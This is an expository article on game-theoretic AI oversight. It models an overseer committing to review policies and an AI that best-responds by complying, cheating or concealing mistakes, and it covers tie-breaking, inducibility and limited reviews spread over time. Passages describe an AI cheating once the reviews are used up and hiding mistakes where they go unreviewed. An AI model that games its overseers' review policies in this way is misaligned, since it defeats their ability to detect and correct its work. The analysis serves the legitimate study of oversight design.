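# What an overseer can force by committing to a review policy, and how ties limit it

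## What does it mean for an overseer to commit, and for an AI to best-respond?

A Stackelberg game is a model of two parties who act in order. The leader commits to a course of action and makes it known, and the follower then does whatever best serves its own interests. Economists first used the model to study competing firms, and researchers have since applied it to arms inspections, border patrols and airport security. It also describes one way to control an AI system whose goals may differ from those of its overseers. The overseers can decide in advance how often they will check the system's work and what they will do if they find misconduct, and they can tell the system what they have decided. If the system pursues its own goals competently, it will adapt its behaviour to this policy, and the overseers can use game theory to work out which behaviour they can bring about.

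The leader is then an overseer and the follower is an AI. Many of the results come from the literature on security, which has a defender in place of the overseer and an attacker in place of the AI. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two such systems that were in daily use at the time. One set random checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigned armed marshals to flights.

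### The inspection game

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, worked out what a leader gains by committing in a broad class of games. Their inspection game is small enough to show every part of the model. The overseer is the inspector, who either reviews a piece of work or lets it through. The AI is the inspectee, who either complies with the rules or cheats, without knowing whether this piece of work will be reviewed. Each cell of the table gives the overseer's payoff and then the AI's.

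| | AI complies | AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer does not review** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| **Overseer reviews** | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |

A payoff is a number that ranks how good a result is for one player, and each player cares only about its own payoffs. The baseline is 0 for both players, when the AI complies and the overseer doesn't review its work. If the overseer reviews honest work, it gets −1 for the time and effort, and the AI still gets 0. If the AI cheats and goes unnoticed, it gets 1 and the overseer gets −10, the overseer's worst result. If a review catches the AI cheating, a heavy penalty leaves the AI with −9. The overseer gets −6, which is better than missing the violation but far worse than if the AI had complied. The overseer therefore wants to keep the AI compliant while reviewing as little as possible, and has little interest in catching it cheating.

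The overseer could adopt a *pure* policy, which here means always reviewing or never reviewing, or a *randomised* policy (a "mixed strategy" in game theory), which attaches a probability to each of its actions. For example, it could review half of all work, chosen at random. The AI cannot know which payoff it will get against a randomised policy, so in the model it compares *expected* payoffs. An expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. If the overseer reviews half the time, cheating gives the AI an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−9) = −4, while complying gives 0. The AI therefore complies, and the overseer's expected payoff is −½ because each review lowers its payoff by 1. If the overseer reviews only one piece in twenty, cheating gives the AI 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. The AI then cheats, and the overseer's expected payoff falls to −9.8.

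Let the overseer's policy be x and the AI's action be a, with expected payoffs u_O(x, a) for the overseer and u_A(x, a) for the AI. A *best response* to x is an action that gives the AI at least as high an expected payoff as any other action, and BR(x) is the set of all best responses to x. If the AI has finitely many actions, this set has at least one member. If it has more than one, the policy produces a *tie*, meaning that the AI is indifferent between those actions. Any random mixture of tied actions is also a best response, because its expected payoff is an average of equal numbers.

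Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) call ties "a fundamentally recurring situation" in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. To make full use of scarce guards, a defender avoids placing too many or too few at any one target, which usually leaves the attacker with several equally attractive targets. In the inspection game, too, the overseer's best policy leaves the AI exactly indifferent between complying and cheating.

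### What commitment adds

The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which some firms dominate others (Başar, Bensoussan and Sethi, 2010, *Differential games with mixed leadership*). In the standard example, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that commits to its output before its rival moves can earn considerably more than if both chose at the same time.

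The inspection game shows why an overseer might need such a commitment. Suppose the two players choose simultaneously. If the overseer expects the AI to comply, the overseer does better to skip the review and save 1. But an AI that expects no review does better to cheat, an overseer that expects cheating does better to review, and an AI that expects a review does better to comply, so the cycle repeats. A commitment ends the cycle because the overseer can no longer skip reviews just because it expects the AI to comply.

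For this to work, the commitment has to meet two conditions, which Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets out. It must be absolute, so that the leader cannot go back on it, and the follower must see it before moving. A mere statement of intent achieves nothing if the leader would later gain by breaking it, because the follower can work that out too. Conitzer illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower Left or Right. With the overseer as leader, the payoffs are:

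| | AI: Left | AI: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Overseer: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, Up is better for the overseer whatever the AI does. The AI can see this and plays Left, so the overseer gets 1. If the overseer can commit to Down, the AI's best response is Right, and the overseer gets 2. The overseer can do even better by randomising. If it plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the AI expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it still plays Right. The overseer's expected payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards one half, the overseer's payoff rises towards 2.5, but at exactly one half the AI is indifferent between Left and Right.

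Here the overseer announces the probabilities. Conitzer distinguishes this from picking a pure policy at random and announcing that policy. Randomisation helps only if the AI can't see the outcome of the draw before it acts. In the inspection game, for example, the overseer might toss a coin each time to decide whether to review. If the AI knows only that the overseer tosses a coin, it complies, and the overseer's expected payoff is −½. If the AI sees how the coin landed before it acts, it complies when there will be a review and cheats when there won't. The overseer then gets −1 or −10 with equal probability, for an expected payoff of −5.5.

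Committing to a pure policy can hurt the overseer. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where a player who commits to a single move is certain to lose. Being able to commit to a randomised policy does not hurt the overseer, provided the AI breaks ties in the overseer's favour. Korzhyk and colleagues credit the argument for this to von Stengel and Zamir. It compares commitment with a *Nash equilibrium* of the simultaneous game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The overseer can always commit to the policy it would have played in that equilibrium. The AI still chooses among its best responses to that policy, and if it picks the one the overseer likes most, the overseer gets at least its equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and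 Zamir's own result is more general. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs under commitment are at least as high as those in the simultaneous game, even if the players there can coordinate through a shared random signal.

Commitment also changes what each side has to know. The overseer must know the AI's payoffs to predict its response. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the AI needs to know only the policy, not what the overseer wants. They note one exception in a footnote, which is that an AI that settles ties in the overseer's favour must know what the overseer prefers.

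### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

When several responses tie for best, the model doesn't predict which one the AI will choose, so a full solution needs a rule for settling ties. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of a policy for the overseer and a response rule for the AI. The rule assigns a best response to every policy the overseer could announce, including those it doesn't. The overseer's policy must be one for which, under that rule, no other policy would give the overseer a higher payoff. Most of the literature uses one of two versions of the rule.

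In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium the AI settles every tie in the overseer's favour. The overseer looks for the policy that does best on that assumption, and its payoff is

H = max over x of [ max over a in BR(x) of u_O(x, a) ].

The inner maximum picks, for a given policy, the best response that the overseer likes most. The outer maximum picks the policy.

In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium the AI settles every tie against the overseer, so a minimum replaces the inner maximum:

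L = sup over x of [ min over a in BR(x) of u_O(x, a) ].

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) uses both formulas and calls H the highest leader payoff and L the lowest. L is the overseer's *guaranteed value*. It can never exceed H, because the worst of several best responses is never better for the overseer than the best of them.

The outer "max" changes to "sup", short for supremum, because the overseer's payoff may approach a ceiling without reaching it. In Conitzer's game the overseer gets 2.49 with a probability of 0.51 on Down and 2.499 with a probability of 0.501. At exactly one half, an AI that settles ties against the overseer switches to Left, and the overseer's payoff drops to 0.5. So L is 2.5, but no policy attains it, and whatever the overseer commits to, a slightly different policy would have been better. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium requires a best policy,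 so this game has no such equilibrium. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2024), in *Lower Stackelberg equilibria*, note that a pessimistic solution can fail to exist even when the payoffs are continuous and the sets of options are closed and bounded, conditions that guarantee a solution to an ordinary maximisation problem.

A strong equilibrium, by contrast, exists in every finite game of this kind, and Guo and colleagues give this as the main reason research on security games adopted it as the standard. Guaranteed existence is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence that a real attacker, or an AI with goals opposed to the overseer's, would choose the response the overseer prefers when indifferent. Researchers also usually argue that the overseer can adjust its policy slightly to make the favourable response the only best one. This works in Conitzer's game, but whether such an adjustment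 exists depends on the game.

Ties would not matter if the players' interests were exactly opposed. In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, if the AI is indifferent between two actions, the overseer is too. The inspection game is not zero-sum. Reviewing honest work lowers the overseer's payoff without changing the AI's, and both players are better off with honest work than with a cheat that a review catches. Caruso and colleagues also describe a middle course between the two extreme tie-breaking rules, the intermediate Stackelberg problem, in which the leader assigns probabilities to the follower's tied responses and maximises its average payoff. This requires information about how the follower tends to break ties, which the payoffs do not supply.

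The pessimistic notion goes back at least to Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, which extended Stackelberg's concept to followers with more than one rational response. Leitmann's generalised strategy guarantees the leader a maximum cost, whichever rational response the follower chooses. The names "strong" and "weak" come from Breton, Alj and Haurie (1988), in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games*. Kiekintveld and colleagues credit the names to that paper and both notions to Leitmann. Caruso and colleagues instead list Leitmann among the first to investigate the pessimistic problem and name other authors for the optimistic one.

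### Three readings of "the overseer can force it"

Because of ties, the claim that an overseer can force some result X is ambiguous. X might be an action by the AI, a payoff for the overseer, or an *outcome*, meaning a probability distribution over the ways the game can end.

On the most generous reading, the overseer can force X if some policy leads to X when the AI breaks any ties in favor of X. The payoff H uses this reading. In Conitzer's game, the overseer can force a payoff of 2.5 in this sense by playing Up and Down with equal probability and relying on the AI to break the tie by playing Right.

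A much stricter reading requires a policy under which X happens whichever best response the AI picks. A payoff of 2.49 meets this requirement, but 2.5 does not. Compliance in the inspection game also meets it, because a review rate of one half makes complying the AI's only best response. When the requirement is met, the overseer doesn't need to know or guess how the AI behaves when indifferent.

A slightly weaker reading requires only that, for any margin, however small, the overseer has a policy that brings it within that margin of X whichever best response the AI picks. Bulinski and colleagues state this condition for the payoff H, requiring that for every ε > 0 there is a policy x_ε such that u_O(x_ε, a) ≥ H − ε for all a in BR(x_ε). Conitzer's game meets it, since the overseer can guarantee 2.49, 2.499 and so on. When a game meets the condition, H and L are equal, and an overseer that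 assumed favourable ties has overestimated what it can achieve, but it can make the error as small as it likes.

When a game does not meet this condition, the error can be large. If the overseer's payoffs in the inspection game stay the same but the AI gets 0 in all four cells, the AI neither gains from cheating nor loses from being caught, so every policy produces a tie. In the strong equilibrium, the overseer never reviews and the AI complies, which gives the overseer a payoff of 0. If the AI instead breaks ties against the overseer, it always cheats, and the overseer does best by reviewing everything, for a payoff of −6. Changing the review rate cannot narrow this gap, because no rate makes the AI prefer complying.

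## Why does the overseer's best policy leave the AI indifferent?

In the original inspection game, unlike the variant where the AI always gets 0, the AI's choice depends on the review rate. If the overseer reviews with probability p, cheating gives the AI an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p, while complying gives it 0. The AI therefore cheats when p is below 1/10 and complies when it is above. At exactly 1/10 the two actions tie, and the overseer does best at this rate, provided the AI complies.

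### The game with and without commitment

If the overseer cannot commit, pure strategies lead only to the cycle described earlier, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players randomise. A player randomises only if it is indifferent between its actions. The overseer must therefore review with probability 1/10, the only rate that makes the AI indifferent, and the AI must cheat with a probability q that makes the overseer indifferent. Skipping the review gives the overseer −10q, and reviewing gives it −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q. These are equal when q = 1/5, which gives the overseer an expected payoff of −2.

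Suppose the overseer commits to an announced review rate p. If p is below 1/10, the AI cheats, and the overseer gets −10(1 − p) − 6p = −10 + 4p, which is worse than −9.6. If p is above 1/10, the AI complies, and the overseer gets −p, because each review of honest work lowers its payoff by 1. The overseer therefore wants the lowest rate at which the AI still complies. If the AI also complies at exactly 1/10, where it is indifferent, that rate is 1/10, and the overseer gets −0.1.

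Commitment changes the AI's behaviour but not the review rate or the AI's payoff, which is 0 either way. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this holds for every two-by-two game with the same circular preferences, as long as the leader prefers compliance to cheating at the tie. Without commitment, the AI complies with probability 4/5 and cheats with probability 1/5, so the overseer's average payoff is 4/5 × (−0.1) + 1/5 × (−9.6) = −2. With commitment, the AI always complies and the overseer gets −0.1.

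The critical rate depends only on the AI's payoffs. It equals the gain from an unnoticed cheat divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty, here 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10. If the penalty rose from 9 to 99, the rate would fall to 1/100, and the committed overseer's payoff would improve to −0.01. Without commitment, the higher penalty would also cut the review rate to 1/100, but the AI would still cheat with probability 1/5, because that probability has to keep the overseer indifferent and so depends only on the overseer's payoffs. The overseer would still get −2.

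Researchers call the version with commitment *inspector leadership*. It goes back to Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), which assumes that the inspector can announce a randomised strategy in advance. The other player has promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), a survey of the field, also treats leadership as naturally suited to inspections.

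Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, dispute part of this reasoning. They point out that an offender can move first by committing a violation, without announcing it. The authorities may see an oil spill, for example, and then decide how hard to look for the polluter. In their model, detection undoes some of the harm, and the enforcer can commit only to the same level of investigation for offences of every size. They find that the enforcer does better to wait if the sanction is low, because offenders then hardly react to an announced policy, and better to commit if the cost of extra enforcement rises slowly. Their objection applies when violations are visible and only the culprit is unknown. In the inspection game, the overseer learns of a violation only by reviewing the work, so it has no earlier sign of one to wait for.

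The advantage of committing is also guaranteed only in games with two players. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that with three or more players, a leader's payoffs can be worse than in the simultaneous game. An overseer that faces several AIs therefore cannot assume it has this advantage.

### Why the optimum lies on a boundary

If the AI strictly prefers to comply, the overseer can save some effort by reviewing slightly less, and the AI will still comply. The overseer can keep reducing review until the AI is indifferent between complying and not complying.

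The same reasoning applies to larger games. Suppose the overseer has m actions, and let its policy x be the list of their probabilities. An action a is a best response to x if

u_A(x, a) ≥ u_A(x, a′) for every other action a′ of the AI.

Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so each of these inequalities cuts the space of policies along a flat surface. The policies that satisfy all of them form a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. With three overseer actions, the space of policies is a triangle, and the AI's possible best responses divide it into polygons that meet along straight edges. In the inspection game, the space is the interval from 0 to 1. Cheating is a best response from 0 to 1/10, and complying is a best response from 1/10 to 1.

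The overseer can find its best policy under favourable ties by maximising u_O(x, a) for each AI action a over the region where a is a best response, then picking the action that gives the highest result. Since u_O(x, a) is also linear in x, it reaches its maximum over a region at one of the region's corners. Some corners lie on the outer edge of the policy space, where the overseer never uses some of its actions. Others lie where regions meet, where the AI is indifferent.

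A corner policy that mixes k of the overseer's actions leaves the AI with at least k best responses. The policy's m probabilities must sum to 1, and at a corner of a region at least m − 1 of the inequalities also hold with equality. The m − k actions the policy doesn't use have probability zero, which accounts for m − k of these equalities. At least k − 1 remain, and each is a tie between a and another of the AI's actions.

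The overseer's best policy avoids a tie only in special cases. If the overseer gained 1 from each review of honest work instead of losing 1, it would review everything, and the AI would strictly prefer to comply. The overseer's payoff can also be constant along a whole side of a region, and then some of its best policies may lie away from the corners. But if the overseer randomises because reviewing honest work lowers its payoff, its best policy will normally leave the AI indifferent.

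The next table shows how much depends on the AI's choice there.

| Review rate | AI's payoff from cheating | AI's best response | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.1 | Cheat | −9.64 |
| 10% | 0 | Either | −0.1 if the AI complies, −9.6 if it cheats |
| 10.1% | −0.01 | Comply | −0.101 |
| 11% | −0.1 | Comply | −0.11 |
| 20% | −1 | Comply | −0.2 |

If the AI settles ties against the overseer, it cheats when the review rate is exactly 10%, so the overseer has to review more often than that. The overseer's payoff is −0.101 at a rate of 10.1% and −0.1001 at 10.01%, and it approaches −0.1 as the rate falls towards 10%. As in Conitzer's game, the guaranteed value equals the payoff under favourable ties, but no policy attains it, so the inspection game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

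### Does an indifferent AI comply?

Most of the literature on inspector leadership assumes that an inspectee who is indifferent between complying and violating will comply. Maschler, as von Stengel recounts, simply postulated this. His indifferent follower gives the "Pareto-optimal" response, which here means the one that helps the leader at no cost to the follower. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir argued in 1991 that no postulate is needed, because compliance follows from *subgame perfection*, a standard requirement on games in which players move in turn.

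In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player chooses optimally at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. In a leadership game, this amounts to a Stackelberg equilibrium with no preset rule for breaking ties.

1. Below 1/10 the AI must cheat, and above 1/10 it must comply. At 1/10 it may do either, or mix the two.
2. Suppose that at 1/10 it cheats with some probability q greater than zero. The overseer's payoff from announcing 1/10 is then −0.1 − 9.5q.
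3. The overseer could announce 1/10 + ε instead, for a small positive ε, and get −0.1 − ε. This is better whenever ε is smaller than 9.5q, so 1/10 is not an optimal policy.
4. No rate above 1/10 is optimal either, since half the margin would do better. Rates below 1/10 give less than −9.6.
5. The overseer therefore has no optimal policy if q is greater than zero, and without one there is no equilibrium. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, q must be zero.

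The *ultimatum game* has the same structure. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer and is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of zero. If the responder might refuse zero, the proposer would want to make the smallest positive offer, which doesn't exist if money is infinitely divisible. So in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts.

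The derivation is valid, but it gives the AI no reason to comply, since the AI gets 0 whether it complies or cheats. The five steps show that the overseer has an exact optimum only if the AI complies at the tie. We can infer that the AI complies if we already assume that the players will reach an equilibrium. Without that assumption, the argument doesn't tell us how an indifferent AI would act, because a game can have no equilibrium.

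The result also depends on the overseer being able to choose any review rate. Suppose it can only choose whole percentages. If the AI cheats when the review rate is 10%, the overseer's best policy is to review 11% of the work, for a payoff of −0.11. That is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so is the one in which the overseer reviews 10% and the AI complies. Subgame perfection therefore no longer settles what the AI does at the tie, so the earlier conclusion about its conduct reflected the review rates available to the overseer rather than a fact about the AI. The ultimatum game changes in the same way if the players divide whole cents, because a responder who refuses zero but accepts one cent is then also part of an equilibrium.

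Avenhaus and Zamir, two of the three who made the argument in 1991, later distinguished indifference from deterrence in practice. Their *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1994), a study of checks on whether nuclear material has gone missing, restates the result that an indifferent plant operator behaves legally. They call the result appealing, but add that the operator "is still not deterred from illegal action since he is indifferent". If the inspector is slightly more severe than the equilibrium requires, the operator strictly prefers legal behaviour, and they reserve the word deterrence for policies with this effect. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, which studies violations that an inspector must detect within a critical time, also excludes ties. It defines inspections as deterring a violation if the inspectee expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally.

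Maschler had also noticed that if the follower does not respond as postulated, the leader can review at slightly above the critical rate and get almost the same payoff. The two justifications therefore lead to the same practical advice in this game, and assuming a favourable tie is harmless as long as "10%" is read as "a little over 10%". An overseer that reviewed at exactly 10% could lose a great deal. If the tied AI tossed a coin, the overseer's payoff would be −4.85. If the tied AI cheats more than one time in five, the overseer does worse than in the equilibrium without commitment.

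In some games, no review policy can make the AI strictly prefer the action the overseer wants. Where a policy can, the AI must prefer that action by a larger margin if it only roughly maximises its payoff.

### False alarms and missed violations

Reviews in the inspection game always reveal the truth, but real inspectors often have to judge from incomplete or noisy evidence. In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Okada distinguishes two errors an inspector can make: raising a false alarm when the other party has behaved legally, and raising no alarm when it has not. A false alarm often hurts both sides, which is one reason Okada thinks models of deterrence should not be zero-sum.

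In the nuclear case, an inspector compares the amount of material a plant should hold with the amount measured. Because measurements are imprecise, material can seem to be missing even if the operator has taken none. The inspector raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more thefts but also produces more false alarms, so the inspector needs better measurements to reduce both errors at once.

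Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, work out which tests keep the inspectee honest. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a violation. The inspectee gains d from an undetected violation, loses b if the inspector detects it, and loses f from a false alarm. Legal behaviour then gives it −fα, and a violation gives it −b(1 − β) + dβ. The two are equal when

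−b + (b + d)β + fα = 0.

With the payoffs of the inspection game, b is 9 and d is 1. If false alarms don't reduce the AI's payoff, the equation gives β = 0.9, so the overseer has to catch one cheat in ten. This agrees with the earlier solution, since an overseer that reviews a tenth of all work without error also catches a tenth of all cheats. Now suppose a false alarm lowers the AI's payoff by 3 and honest work triggers one 10% of the time. The tie then occurs at β = 0.87, and the overseer has to catch 13% of cheats. The required rate is higher because false alarms make honesty less attractive to the AI.

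The best test again leaves the AI indifferent. As long as the AI complies, the overseer loses only from false alarms, so it raises the alarm threshold until raising it further would make the AI cheat. Avenhaus and Zamir note that the inspector's payoff jumps at the line where the operator is indifferent and is undefined on it, because any response there is optimal for the operator. In their general characterisation of equilibrium, Avenhaus and Okada leave open what an indifferent operator does. When they solve specific versions of the game, indifference becomes the case that matters, and their theorem assigns legal behaviour to the operator there.

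In the original game, the overseer can get a margin of safety by reviewing slightly more often, which takes a little extra effort and doesn't harm an honest AI. With noisy evidence, the overseer gets its margin by lowering the threshold for an alarm, and part of the burden falls on honest AIs, which face more false alarms.

Even a test that carries no information can keep the operator honest in this model. Avenhaus and Zamir consider an inspector who raises alarms at random, so that β = 1 − α. They assume that an alarm leads to a check that uncovers any theft, so a guilty operator loses more from an alarm than an innocent one. In the example above, if the AI loses 3 from a false alarm, it is indifferent when the overseer raises an alarm on one in seven pieces of work. An informative test lets the overseer make the AI indifferent with fewer false alarms.

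If the inspector collects evidence in several stages, it also has to decide when to raise an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada find that if neither side cares how early an alarm comes, the inspector can wait until the last stage, when it has the most evidence. They also study an endless sequence of stages in which the inspector wants early detection and the inspectee wants late detection. Under suitable assumptions, the inspector can then judge a test by two numbers, the average time until an alarm when the inspectee is honest and when it is not.

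### Reviews spread over time

An overseer may be able to review only a few of many pieces of work, and an AI that sees which pieces have been reviewed can count the reviews used. Von Stengel models this as a game with n periods, m inspections and an inspectee that intends to commit up to k violations. A detected violation ends the game. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect by using something like a roulette wheel, with probabilities that the inspectee can verify.

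The smallest case has two pieces of work, one review and an AI that intends to cheat at most once. The payoffs for cheating are the same as in the inspection game, but reviewing doesn't lower the overseer's payoff, because the limit is now having only one review. The overseer reviews the first piece with probability p. If the AI complies on the first piece, it can cheat safely on the second when the review has been used and has to comply otherwise, so its expected payoff is p. If it cheats on the first piece, its expected payoff is 1 − 10p. These payoffs are equal when p = 1/11.

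With commitment, the AI complies on the first piece and cheats on the second only if the overseer has used up its review. The overseer uses its review on the first piece with probability 1/11, and its expected payoff is about −0.91. Without commitment, the overseer reviews the first piece with the same probability, but the AI cheats on that piece with probability 5/7, and the overseer's expected payoff falls to about −7.1. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's probabilities are the same with and without commitment for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. Von Stengel also proves that, under commitment, the inspectee acts legally while any inspections remain and then violates as often as it can or wants to.

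Committing to a policy cannot make up for having too few reviews. With ten pieces of work and one review, the overseer reviews each of the first nine pieces with probability 1/19 and the last with probability 10/19. The AI complies until the review happens and cheats afterwards, so it gets away with a violation with probability 9/19, almost half the time.

The overseer's schedule does not depend on how many violations the AI has committed or still intends to commit, so the overseer can follow it without knowing what happened in the periods it did not inspect. Von Stengel shows that this independence requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward at stake.

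The AI is indifferent between cheating and complying in every period in which it still intends to cheat and the overseer has some reviews left, but too few to cover the remaining work. An overseer that does not want to rely on the AI breaking ties in its favour must review slightly more often than indifference requires in each of these periods, and every early review leaves fewer for later. In the game with two pieces, it could review the first with probability 1/10 instead of 1/11. The AI would then strictly prefer to comply on the first piece, but the second would go unreviewed slightly more often, and the overseer's payoff would fall from about −0.91 to −1.

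## When can a small change of policy settle a tie?

In the inspection game, an overseer that doubts a favourable tie can review 10.1% of the work instead of 10% and lose almost nothing. If the AI gets 0 whatever happens, no review rate helps. Von Stengel and Zamir worked out what separates the two cases. Their theory covers every game in which both players have finitely many actions, the overseer commits to any mixture of its actions, and the AI then moves once. (An overseer with limited staff may be unable to raise one review rate without lowering another, and then the small adjustment may not exist.)

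### Inducible actions

An action of the AI is *inducible* if it is the AI's only best response to at least one of the overseer's policies. In the inspection game, both complying and cheating are inducible, since the AI strictly prefers complying above the critical rate and cheating below it. If the AI gets 0 in every cell, neither action is inducible.

The policy that makes the AI strictly prefer an action may be a bad one for the overseer. Reviewing everything makes the AI comply, for example, but costs ten times as much as reviewing a tenth. This doesn't matter, because the overseer needs only a little of that policy. Let x\* be the overseer's favourite among the policies to which action a is a best response, tied or not, and let z be any policy to which a is the only best response. The overseer follows z with a small probability ε and x\* the rest of the time:

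x_ε = (1 − ε)x\* + εz.

Since expected payoffs are linear in the overseer's probabilities, the AI's advantage from choosing a over another action a′ is

u_A(x_ε, a) − u_A(x_ε, a′) = (1 − ε)[u_A(x\*, a) − u_A(x\*, a′)] + ε[u_A(z, a) − u_A(z, a′)].

The first bracket is never negative, because a is a best response to x\*. The second is positive, because a is the only best response to z, so a is the AI's only best response to x_ε, however small ε is. The overseer's payoff is (1 − ε)u_O(x\*, a) + εu_O(z, a), which approaches u_O(x\*, a) as ε shrinks. The overseer can therefore get nearly the best payoff attached to any inducible action without knowing how the AI settles ties.

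In the inspection game, x\* is a review rate of 10% and z is a rate of 100%, so ε = 1/100 gives a rate of 10.9%, just above the tie.

The same argument explains why commitment helped the overseer so much in the inspection game. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, consider Nash equilibria in which both players use all of their actions. In such an equilibrium, the AI is indifferent between its actions, and the overseer's payoff is an average over them. Unless all of these actions are equally good for the overseer, one of them gives it more than the average, as complying does in the inspection game. If that action is inducible, the overseer can commit to almost the same policy as in the equilibrium and get the better payoff for certain.

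### Testing whether an action is inducible

Trying out policies can show that an action is inducible but can't rule it out. Von Stengel and Zamir's test compares the AI's own actions instead. An action a is not inducible if and only if some mixture of the AI's other actions gives the AI at least as high a payoff as a does against every policy. Every policy is an average of the overseer's pure actions, so it is enough to compare payoffs against each pure action.

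The test has to consider mixtures of alternatives, because a mixture can match a at every review rate even when no single alternative does. Suppose the AI in the inspection game could also cheat on half of each piece of work, with payoffs halfway between those of complying and cheating, which are 0.5 without a review and −4.5 with one. Complying is worse than this half-measure if there is no review, and full cheating is worse if there is one. But tossing a coin between complying and cheating gives the AI the same expected payoff as the half-measure at every review rate. The half-measure is a best response only at a review rate of exactly 10%, where it ties with both of the others.

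For one direction of the proof, suppose a mixture y of other actions does at least as well as a against every policy. The payoff from y is an average over the actions in it, so against any given policy at least one of those actions does at least as well as a. So a is never the only best response.

The other direction uses the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Suppose the overseer chooses x to make the difference u_A(x, a) − u_A(x, y) large, and an opponent chooses a mixture y of the AI's other actions to make it small. By the theorem, the largest difference the overseer can guarantee equals the lowest upper limit the opponent can enforce, and t denotes this shared value. If a is not inducible, the overseer can't guarantee a positive difference, so t is at most zero. The opponent then has a mixture y that keeps the difference at or below zero for every x, and this is the mixture in the test.

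The value t is also the solution of a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly even if there are many actions. With i running over the overseer's pure actions and x_i as their probabilities, the program is:

maximise t, subject to

Σ_i x_i [u_A(i, a) − u_A(i, a′)] ≥ t for every other action a′ of the AI,

Σ_i x_i = 1 and every x_i ≥ 0.

The solution t is the largest margin by which the overseer can make the AI prefer a to everything else. If t is positive, a is inducible, and the x that solves the program can be used as z in the mixing argument. If t is negative, a is never a best response, and the overseer can ignore it. The only problem case is when t is exactly zero, because the AI might then choose a, but only at a policy where some alternative is equally good for it.

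In the inspection game, the margin is 9 for complying and 1 for cheating, and would be 0 for the half-measure. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls the smallest margin across all the AI's actions the game's *inducibility gap*.

### When the wanted reply is never the only best one

Suppose an AI has made a mistake in its work and can disclose or conceal it. The overseer can make a spot check, which misses the mistake, or a full review, which finds it. The AI loses a point for the mistake if the overseer learns of it, whether through disclosure or through a full review. Counting that loss as the baseline of 0, the payoffs are:

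| | AI discloses | AI conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer makes a spot check** | 10, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Overseer makes a full review** | 9, 0 | 5, 0 |

For the AI, concealing *weakly dominates* disclosing, meaning that it is better if there is a spot check and equally good if there is a full review. If the overseer makes a full review with probability p, the AI's expected payoff is 1 − p from concealing and 0 from disclosing. The AI therefore conceals at every p below 1, and the overseer's expected payoff is 3 + 2p. At p = 1 the AI is indifferent, and the overseer gets 9 if the AI discloses and 5 if it conceals.

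The highest payoff H is therefore 9 and the guaranteed value L is 5. The overseer can't close this gap by adjusting the review rate, since reviewing everything already puts p at its limit and any lower rate makes the AI strictly prefer to conceal. The program gives the same result, since the margin for disclosing is 0 − (1 − p), which has a maximum of zero at p = 1.

A change to the AI's payoffs does close the gap. If the AI gets a bonus of 0.01 for disclosing, it strictly prefers to disclose whenever p is above 0.99. Ignoring the overseer's loss from giving the bonus, L and H are then both 9.01, so the guaranteed value rises from 5 to 9.01.

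### When the AI has no reason to choose between two replies

A small change of policy also fails to settle a tie when two actions are *equivalent*, meaning they give the AI the same payoff under every policy. Suppose an AI's work has two parts, A and B, and its mistakes can end up in either. The overseer has time to review only one part. The AI would rather the overseer review B, but its payoff doesn't depend on where the mistakes are.

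| | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer reviews A** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Overseer reviews B** | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |

Here the AI's payoff depends on which part the overseer reviews, but the AI has no reason to prefer one column to the other. If it settles ties in the overseer's favour, the overseer reviews A, the AI leaves its mistakes in A, and H is 4. If it settles ties against the overseer, reviewing only A yields 0 and reviewing only B yields 1. The overseer then does best to review A with probability 1/3, which yields 2 wherever the mistakes are, so L is 2.

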